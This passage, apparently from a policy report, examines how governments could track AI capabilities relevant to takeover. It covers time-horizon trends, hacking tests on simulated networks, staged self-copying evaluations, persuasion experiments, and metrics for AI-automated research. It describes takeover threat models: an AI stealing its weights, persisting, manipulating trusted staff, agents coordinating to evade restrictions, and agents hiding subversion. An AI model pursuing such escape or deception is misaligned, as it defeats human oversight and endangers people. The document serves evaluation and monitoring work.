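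The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by letting the human times vary. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. One untested possibility is that stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, in which case METR has underestimated the length of those tasks and growth has been faster than it looks.

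Errors in the horizons still matter to a government waiting for models to reach a particular level. An error by a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, it moves the date at which models reach that level by more than four months.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the same proportional increase in the time a task takes people does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models, whereas difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks. If it does, horizons could rise sharply when models reach that range, even if their underlying ability changes little.

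### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its latest estimates on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

The update used a new set of tasks, many of them far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also added open-ended work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it should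 not be taken as a measure of judgment.

If danger began at a horizon of 160 hours, as in the earlier hypothetical, models with 27-hour horizons would be about 2.6 doublings away (log₂(160/27)). That is about nine months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 18 months if they double every seven.

A doubling time is more reliable when it is fitted to many models tested on the same tasks than when it is calculated from two readings. The two best-known readings put the leading model's horizon at about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. However, the two readings come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks changes the horizons. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The true doubling time would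 be about 4.9 months if the new tasks inflated the 27-hour reading by 55%, and about 3.4 months if they reduced it by 57%. The comparison also ignores every model in between.

Naam (2026) published a harsher criticism the day after the update. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark results with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs in their internal work. Naam estimated models' 80% horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

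The direction of this gap is unsurprising, because METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as three days of an employee's ordinary work. The comparison matters less for takeover steps with a clear, checkable result, such as breaking into a server.

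### Why long tasks are hard to measure

A test is saturated when the best models pass almost all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. By the end of February, METR was calling the set nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is very expensive. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold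 in a year, so keeping up would require 320-hour tasks and 32,000 hours of work a year later.

Researchers are looking for cheaper methods. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from which models solve it, calibrates this difficulty against tasks with known human times, and predicts human times for new tasks without another human study. This could save a lot of money for tasks similar in length to the calibration tasks. For tasks longer than any of those, the method has to assume that the relationship between difficulty and time stays the same, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows why that is risky.

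Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Cotra points out that a project of several months is often a collection of smaller jobs, whereas several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If long projects split cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, and a horizon in hours would no longer be very informative. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

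### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index does not require data on how long tasks take humans. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. In spring 2026 it included 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

The index relies on item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. This method estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time, from who got what right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the standard formula for a mathematics index of the same type:

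expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − D))).

The model's ability is θ, the test's difficulty is *D*, and *a* describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

Overlap between tests lets the index connect old models with new ones. Suppose an old test has difficulty 0, a new one has difficulty 3, and *a* is 1 for both.

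| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 50% | Not taken |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Late | 4 | Not taken | 73% |

The early and late models have no test in common. But the old test places the middle model two units above the early one, and the new test places the late model two units above the middle one, so the late model must be four units above the early one. The example also shows how saturation hides progress. If ability rose from 4 to 6, the score would rise from 98.2% to 99.8% on the old test, which is easy to mistake for noise, and from 73% to 95% on the new one.

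The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch sets them by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index can therefore absorb new benchmarks as long as some models take both old and new ones, but a government cannot easily tell what a system could do with ten more points. A time horizon is easier to interpret but covers a much narrower range of skills. The two measures are closely related, because METR's method is also a form of item response theory, with the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated abilities from METR's data without converting them into hours, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published trend.

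The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, probably with more coding and agent tasks. According to Todd, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months' worth of progress in two months on that version, while outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's scale.

### Telling a faster trend from noise

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a typical example of a model that seems to break a trend. Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, general skills that make ever longer tasks easier, and AI already speeding up Anthropic's research. Only the last two would steepen the long-run slope. A single model is not enough to tell whether the slope has changed, so Todd advised checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the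 trend.

Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to overreact to one result. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she extended the trend and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. In February, Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. Cotra decided that she had been much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by then, but one noisy measurement seems to have made her forecast worse.

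The 80% horizon can serve as a check because it depends less on the few longest tasks. Todd noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on or just below it at 80%. If a model had really become much better, both horizons should normally have risen.

A few releases are not enough to estimate a trend's slope precisely. Suppose horizons truly double every 3.6 months, or 0.28 doublings a month, and individual models typically scatter around the line by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. The standard error of the slope is the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the release dates from their average. With six releases two months apart, that is 0.58/√70, or 0.07 doublings a month. The 95% interval for the doubling time then runs from 2.4 to 7.1 months, so the analyst could not rule out the old seven-month trend. Twelve releases at the same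 spacing narrow the interval to between 3.1 and 4.4 months, but collecting them takes almost two years.

Real analyses have similar problems. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when models would handle a 40-hour week or a 2,000-hour year of human work. It resamples the models 10,000 times and gives a range for each date. Resampling is a sensible way to show how much the dates depend on which models happen to be in the data, but the ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about METR's tasks.

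The analyst's choice of start date can matter more than any of this. Using the same January 2026 task set, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (with older estimates for the earliest models), 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. None of these is wrong, but someone who tries several start dates and reports the most dramatic result will usually find an acceleration, even in data that contain only noise. Analysts can guard against this by fixing the start date beforehand or reporting results for several dates.

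Epoch AI used a stricter test in April 2026. It took four measures of capability and fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that rise ever more steeply. A flexible curve will always match past data at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. It also removed data points one at a time to see whether outliers changed which curve came out best.

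Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. The fourth measure, which allowed only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had little early data for it. The first three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the finding may not extend to other skills.

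This is good evidence, but it arrived slowly. Reasoning models came out in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, recounts that METR's first paper suggested in March 2025, based on six models, that progress might have sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and called this somewhat faster but not much faster. Epoch's analysis appeared eight months later. A government with nine months of lead time cannot wait over a year for statistical confirmation, so it should plan for the faster trend as soon as the data make it plausible.

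A jump in capabilities is also hard to distinguish from a steeper slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the published points quite well.

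Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and objects that no scale exists on which one unit always means the same amount of capability, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the choice of axis. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours form a steepening curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted as logarithms. Lewis is right that this undermines claims about how much better one model is than another. Monitoring can still work, because a threshold only requires that models be ranked correctly, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks mostly do this. Estimating when models will reach the threshold requires only that the past pattern on the chosen scale continue, which analysts can test with held-out data, as Epoch did.

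### Could capabilities jump?

A trend gives no warning if the next model jumps far above it. A jump of *k* doublings shortens the warning by *k* times the doubling time. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a twofold jump removes 3.6 months of warning. An eightfold jump removes almost 11 months, more than the nine the trend takes to rise from 27 to 160 hours.

The record of broad measures is fairly reassuring. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that much larger training runs would take models to eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. None of that year's models made a very large jump, despite big increases in training scale. Even the arrival of reasoning models, the clearest break in Epoch's data, was a modest step followed by a faster trend. METR's long-run chart shows steady growth with some scatter.

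Progress on individual skills has been less predictable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every completed run. Success can appear this suddenly even when a model improves gradually. If an attack has 30 steps and a model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 4% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 21%, and at 99% it completes 74%. An evaluator who records only completed attacks would see almost no success and then a jump. Also recording how far each attempt got would show steady progress, which makes it one of the easiest ways to get earlier warning.

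Repeated testing will not catch every jump. A new training method could improve all the steps at once, as the reasoning models did to some extent. If long projects do split into shorter ones, better tools for coordinating teams of agents could extend what existing models can do. Developers may also leave long gaps between releases, so that outsiders see several months of steady internal progress all at once. Testing models during training as well as at release would remove this last kind of surprise.

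People who use a trend to set a warning threshold can also leave room for a jump. If the danger began at 160 hours and an eightfold jump were possible, the threshold would have to be 20 hours or lower. According to METR's November figures, the leading public models are already above 20 hours.

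## Tests of hacking, self-copying, acquiring resources and persuasion

Evaluators test separately whether a particular model could break into a company's network or talk an employee into handing over a password, because a rising time horizon does not show this. AISI has published results on all four skills in this section. The hacking scores changed the most in 2026.

### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

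The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag task. Evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's set of 95 such tasks, which has four levels of difficulty ranging from one suited to a technically minded novice to one suited to a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

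AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. These tasks suit people with one to three years' experience. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on tasks one level below expert, so those tasks can no longer measure much further progress.

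Each task tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a small company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

To finish all 32 steps, a model has to keep track of what it has found, decide what to try next and recover when something fails. Scores on separate tasks are a poor measure of this. If a model had a 73% chance of succeeding at each step and could not retry, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so three times in ten. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert task, but some of the difference must come from the model's ability to notice a failure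 and try something else.

AISI also counted how many steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so the step counts gave some warning before any model could finish the range. Models got further when AISI let them process more text, right up to its limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the score depends partly on the tester's budget. It also depends on the exact version tested. Mythos Preview at first got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, but a newer version of the same model later completed both ranges.

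### From zero to the ceiling

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. A run succeeded if the model gained administrative control of the research part of the network.

AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table combines run counts from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) with times and costs from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

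| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so this indicator went from zero to its maximum in about four months. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". But models solved it the first time AISI used it. A government that had set its warning threshold at a 50% success rate would have seen the rate go from 0% to 100% with no reading in between.

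Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so a later model could be more reliable without scoring higher. Time and cost can still change after the score reaches its maximum. A budget of $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs of GPT-6 Astra at its median cost and about 60 of GPT-6.2 Astra, and an attacker who can afford more attempts can succeed with a lower success rate per attempt.

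Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without the hacking safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security team, so nobody investigated alarms or cut off the intruder. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services or real users. An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold.

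The setup error matters less for takeover risk than for ordinary crime, because an AI agent that writes software for a company already works inside the network, while a criminal has to get in from outside. Switching off the safeguards also makes sense in a test of capability. The lack of a security team is the serious gap, because METR found early in 2026 that agents were weak at stealth and at anticipating opponents. Zero Energy provides no evidence on whether the Astra models have overcome that weakness.

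In other respects AISI may have underestimated the models. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. The results also support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk.

The change looks less abrupt on a test with more difficulty levels. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that evaluates AI models, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. This is a large improvement, but scores are still low enough for the test to measure further gains. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the testers' difficulty ratings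 did not match how hard the challenges were for that model.

Hacking scores can also jump without a new model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. AISI saw a smaller gain in 2025, when two weeks of work on the harness raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points. Evaluators who improve their harness should therefore rerun some older models with it.

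Now that Zero Energy has been solved, the next important change would be a model succeeding against people actively defending the network. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside it. For assessing takeover risk, it would be more useful to add a security team that investigates alarms and to measure how long the model keeps its access.

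### Self-copying

AISI tests for self-copying with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that splits the task into stages. A model has to obtain its own weights (its trained parameters), obtain computing power, copy the weights onto the new machines and keep access to those machines. Each stage has smaller tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI runs each task ten times and scores the model by its average success rate.

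In early 2023 the best model scored below 5% on a group of 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models scored above 60%. In results from the third quarter of 2025, the top five models were best at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

An average of 60% therefore does not mean a 60% chance of completing the whole chain. The following invented models all have the same average.

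| Model | Obtain weights | Obtain computing power | Copy | Persist | Average | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 6% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The last column is the product of the success rates at the four stages. This assumes that the model gets one try at each stage and that its success at one does not affect its chances at the next. Under those assumptions, a model that averages 60% across the four stages has at most a 13% chance of completing all of them.

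Real chains are harder than this in some ways and easier in others. Evaluators who test a stage by itself set up its starting point correctly, whereas in a real chain the model would have to continue from any mistakes it had already made. It would also have to stay unnoticed throughout. But if an attempt failed, it could try again on other machines.

The tasks are also simplified versions of what a model would face outside the laboratory. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in reality, or that it would try without being told to.

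These results cover models from no later than October 2025, so they are too old to describe the frontier in December 2026. The scores have probably risen since, because self-copying needs autonomy, reasoning and coding, and AISI regards the hacking gains of spring 2026 as a by-product of broader progress in all three. The most informative new result would be a rise in the copying and persistence scores, or a model completing the whole chain unaided even once. A higher average might only mean that models had become even better at buying computing power.

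Open-weight models can skip the first stage because their weights are already public, but they are somewhat less capable than closed models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Acquiring resources

RepliBench covers the first steps in acquiring resources, such as opening an account and making a purchase. A system that escaped its developer would also need to keep paying for its computing power, or keep stealing it. Evaluators could test this by giving an agent a fixed budget in a simulated economy and checking whether it still had money after a month.

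GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, so an agent working continuously at that rate would have to earn roughly $260 a day to cover its costs. A shift would occur when agents reliably earn more than they cost to run, because they could then pay for additional copies. Cheaper computing power would bring that point closer even if the agents did not improve.

An agent may also get money because someone gives it access. AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and sorted them by how much they let an AI system do on its own. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let AI systems carry out transactions rather than only read data. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as advertised, and the listings do not include private tools. The study still usefully complements the capability tests,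 because an agent that operates its user's account does not need to pass an identity check that the user has already passed.

### Persuasion

Testing persuasion requires people, which makes it slower and more expensive than testing hacking. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The team included AISI researchers, and *Science* later published the work.

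Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in points between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation, and they set no pass mark.

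The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. In the one experiment that included a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made models more persuasive:

- Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
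- Two versions of GPT-4o that probably used the same amount of computing power differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.
- Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive. When it chose the replies, the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model that could run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine, about the same as the older GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. However, 30% of the model's factual claims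 would then be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, since a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive.

The difference between the two GPT-4o versions is the most important finding for monitoring. If a change in later training affects persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale does, computing power is a poor guide to persuasiveness, and evaluators would have to test each major version. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test would need about 3,900 participants per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-point difference between two models. Adjusting for participants' initial opinions would reduce that number.

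It is less clear how these effects compare with human persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which 5,267 people either talked with a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or did neither. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarizes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. This effect is smaller than most of those in the British experiments, perhaps because people hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about individual policies.

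These experiments are informative about election campaigns but much less so about takeover. The participants were paid volunteers who talked with an AI system for a few minutes and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. A system trying to escape control might spend months working with an administrator, a general or a minister, becoming useful and trusted before it asked for anything. It would need that person to do something, such as share a password or approve a request, which they could do without changing any political opinion.

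Averages are also the wrong statistic for this purpose, because a system may need only one of many administrators to grant an improper request. A better test would have consenting staff in a mock organization work with an agent for several weeks, then count how many rule-breaking requests they approved. The small effect of personal information in the British experiments does not show what an agent could do with months of shared work and private messages.

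### What the tests show together

Models do best on the early steps of a takeover. They can break into a well-secured network when nobody responds, and by 2025 they could often obtain computing power and money in simplified settings. There is the least evidence that they can stay in place once people are searching for them, and METR's agents also fell short there in early 2026. This shortfall may no longer protect anyone, because the self-copying results are over a year old and Zero Energy showed how much a score can change in a few months.

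The results also come from different models. The hacking figures are for GPT-6.2 Astra, the self-copying figures are for models from 2025, and the persuasion experiments ended in May 2025. A takeover would need one system, or group of systems, with all the necessary skills. No model here has results for every skill, so evaluators can't say which step would stop today's strongest model. Running every test except persuasion on the same few models would be an inexpensive improvement.

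There is no good test of long-term political strategy. A plan to gain influence over a government may take years to succeed or fail, luck plays a large part, and nobody can rerun the same situation with a different model. Evaluators could have agents compete with experienced politicians or diplomats in simulations lasting several weeks. This would reveal serious weaknesses, but winning would be weak evidence of political skill because the designers must decide in advance which moves are possible and how the public reacts.

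Coordination among many agents is easier to test. Evaluators could divide a forbidden task so that no single agent had enough access to finish it, monitor the agents' messages, and count how often the group succeeded unnoticed. They would repeat this with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. If larger groups succeeded more often, the danger would depend on how many copies a company was running, and testing one copy at a time would miss it. Huang and colleagues included scenarios in which agents worked together to get around restrictions, but these were short simulations.

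More realistic tests carry their own risks. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different hacking evaluation, in July 2026, in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Tests of political influence or large groups of agents would need isolation like Zero Energy's, which would make them safer but less like the situations they are supposed to predict.

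## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI helps its developers work faster, models will sooner gain the other abilities a takeover would need, such as breaking into a defended network or keeping copies of themselves running. Faster progress also shortens the time between a warning and the danger. If progress became twice as fast, a warning expected in 12 months would come in six, and the nine months that would have followed it would shrink to four and a half. Laws and safety tests would take as long to prepare as before, unless AI sped those up too.

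AI research automation means AI systems do the work of developing AI. Full automation, with no human involvement, is often called recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that AI agents already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards.

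Outsiders could easily miss a speedup in AI research, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, discussed this problem with AI researchers, forecasters and officials at a closed workshop in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside them.

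### The feedback loop and what could slow it

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes three stages in the feedback loop through which AI can speed up AI research: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on all three stages.

The second stage could fail because research needs experiments as well as labour, and experiments take time and computing power. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half for writing code and half for running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks, only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Researchers can run more experiments at once only if they have enough computing power.

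Diminishing returns affect the third stage, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take nine months and the third about seven. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second will take 15 months and the third about 19. AI is doing more and more of the research in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second.

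Experts disagree about which case is more realistic. Toner and colleagues report that the workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants broadly agreed that extremely fast acceleration was possible and that preparation should start now.

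New data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI takes over most of the coding, for example, one expert may conclude that it will soon do the rest of the job, while another may conclude that coding was the easy part and that progress now depends on scientific judgment. To tell who is right, researchers would also have to measure how well AI does the rest of the job.

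### What companies and governments could track

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores, the main evidence so far, may not reflect how far companies have automated real research or what the consequences are. They propose metrics that cover what AI can do, how staff use it, how companies spend their money, and how well people can still oversee the work.

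The first group consists of tests on AI research tasks and randomized trials that compare humans with AI. Outside evaluators can test released models, but they need a developer's cooperation to test unreleased ones. Most benchmarks focus on software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them. High scores can also overstate the benefit, because fitting AI into real work takes effort.

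Trials in real workplaces avoid some of these problems, but they are becoming harder to run. METR began one in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. In February 2026, METR judged the data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

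The second group covers how staff use AI in practice. It includes surveys of their productivity, records of how they spend their time, and counts of the high-stakes decisions in which they use AI. Companies hold nearly all of this data. Surveys are easy to run but can be badly wrong. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recounts an earlier METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

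Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI had made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable but three times as fast. METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

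Records of working time are more objective but hard to interpret. Kwa modelled researchers who used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code. Depending on how well extra code can substitute for other work, they might now spend 17% or 83% of their time coding. Their research output would be almost the same in either case, at 2.75 or 2.91 times the old level. A government that saw only the time records from two such companies might think they had automated very different amounts of research.

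A third group of metrics covers staff numbers, how computing power is divided between activities, and capital's share of research spending. If a company automates its research, it should spend more on computers relative to people. Companies have the exact figures, but outsiders can estimate staff numbers and computing power from public sources. These metrics can also change for other reasons. For example, a company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computers has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its spending on computers to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% even if AI does no more of the research.

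The last group concerns what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, or by leaving fewer people who know the systems well enough to notice mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, since AI systems produce detailed logs and can help review work.

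A company can list what its AI systems have permission to do, count the incidents in which they subvert the research process, and check finished work for errors its reviewers missed. The incident count is the easiest of these to misread, because it falls both when systems behave better and when they get better at avoiding detection. Chan and colleagues therefore want to combine metrics. If a company uses AI in more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

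They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, especially if a system tries to hide its misbehaviour. A company's measurements could then show both kinds of research doubling in speed while its real safety progress fell behind.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, which could combine companies' data into industry-wide figures. They suggest starting with the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and capital's share of spending. Industry-wide figures would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide what a government would most need to know, which is whether one company is far ahead of the others.

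Few governments have data on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Toner and colleagues, information about research automation came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and the first transparency laws for frontier AI did not focus on it. Based on AISI's description of current practice, governments could make a simple request that companies report every few months which research decisions people still make and how often they overrule an AI system's choice. The overrule rate matters because a company where people approve every AI proposal may have automated more than its official procedures show.

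### METR's assessment of Anthropic

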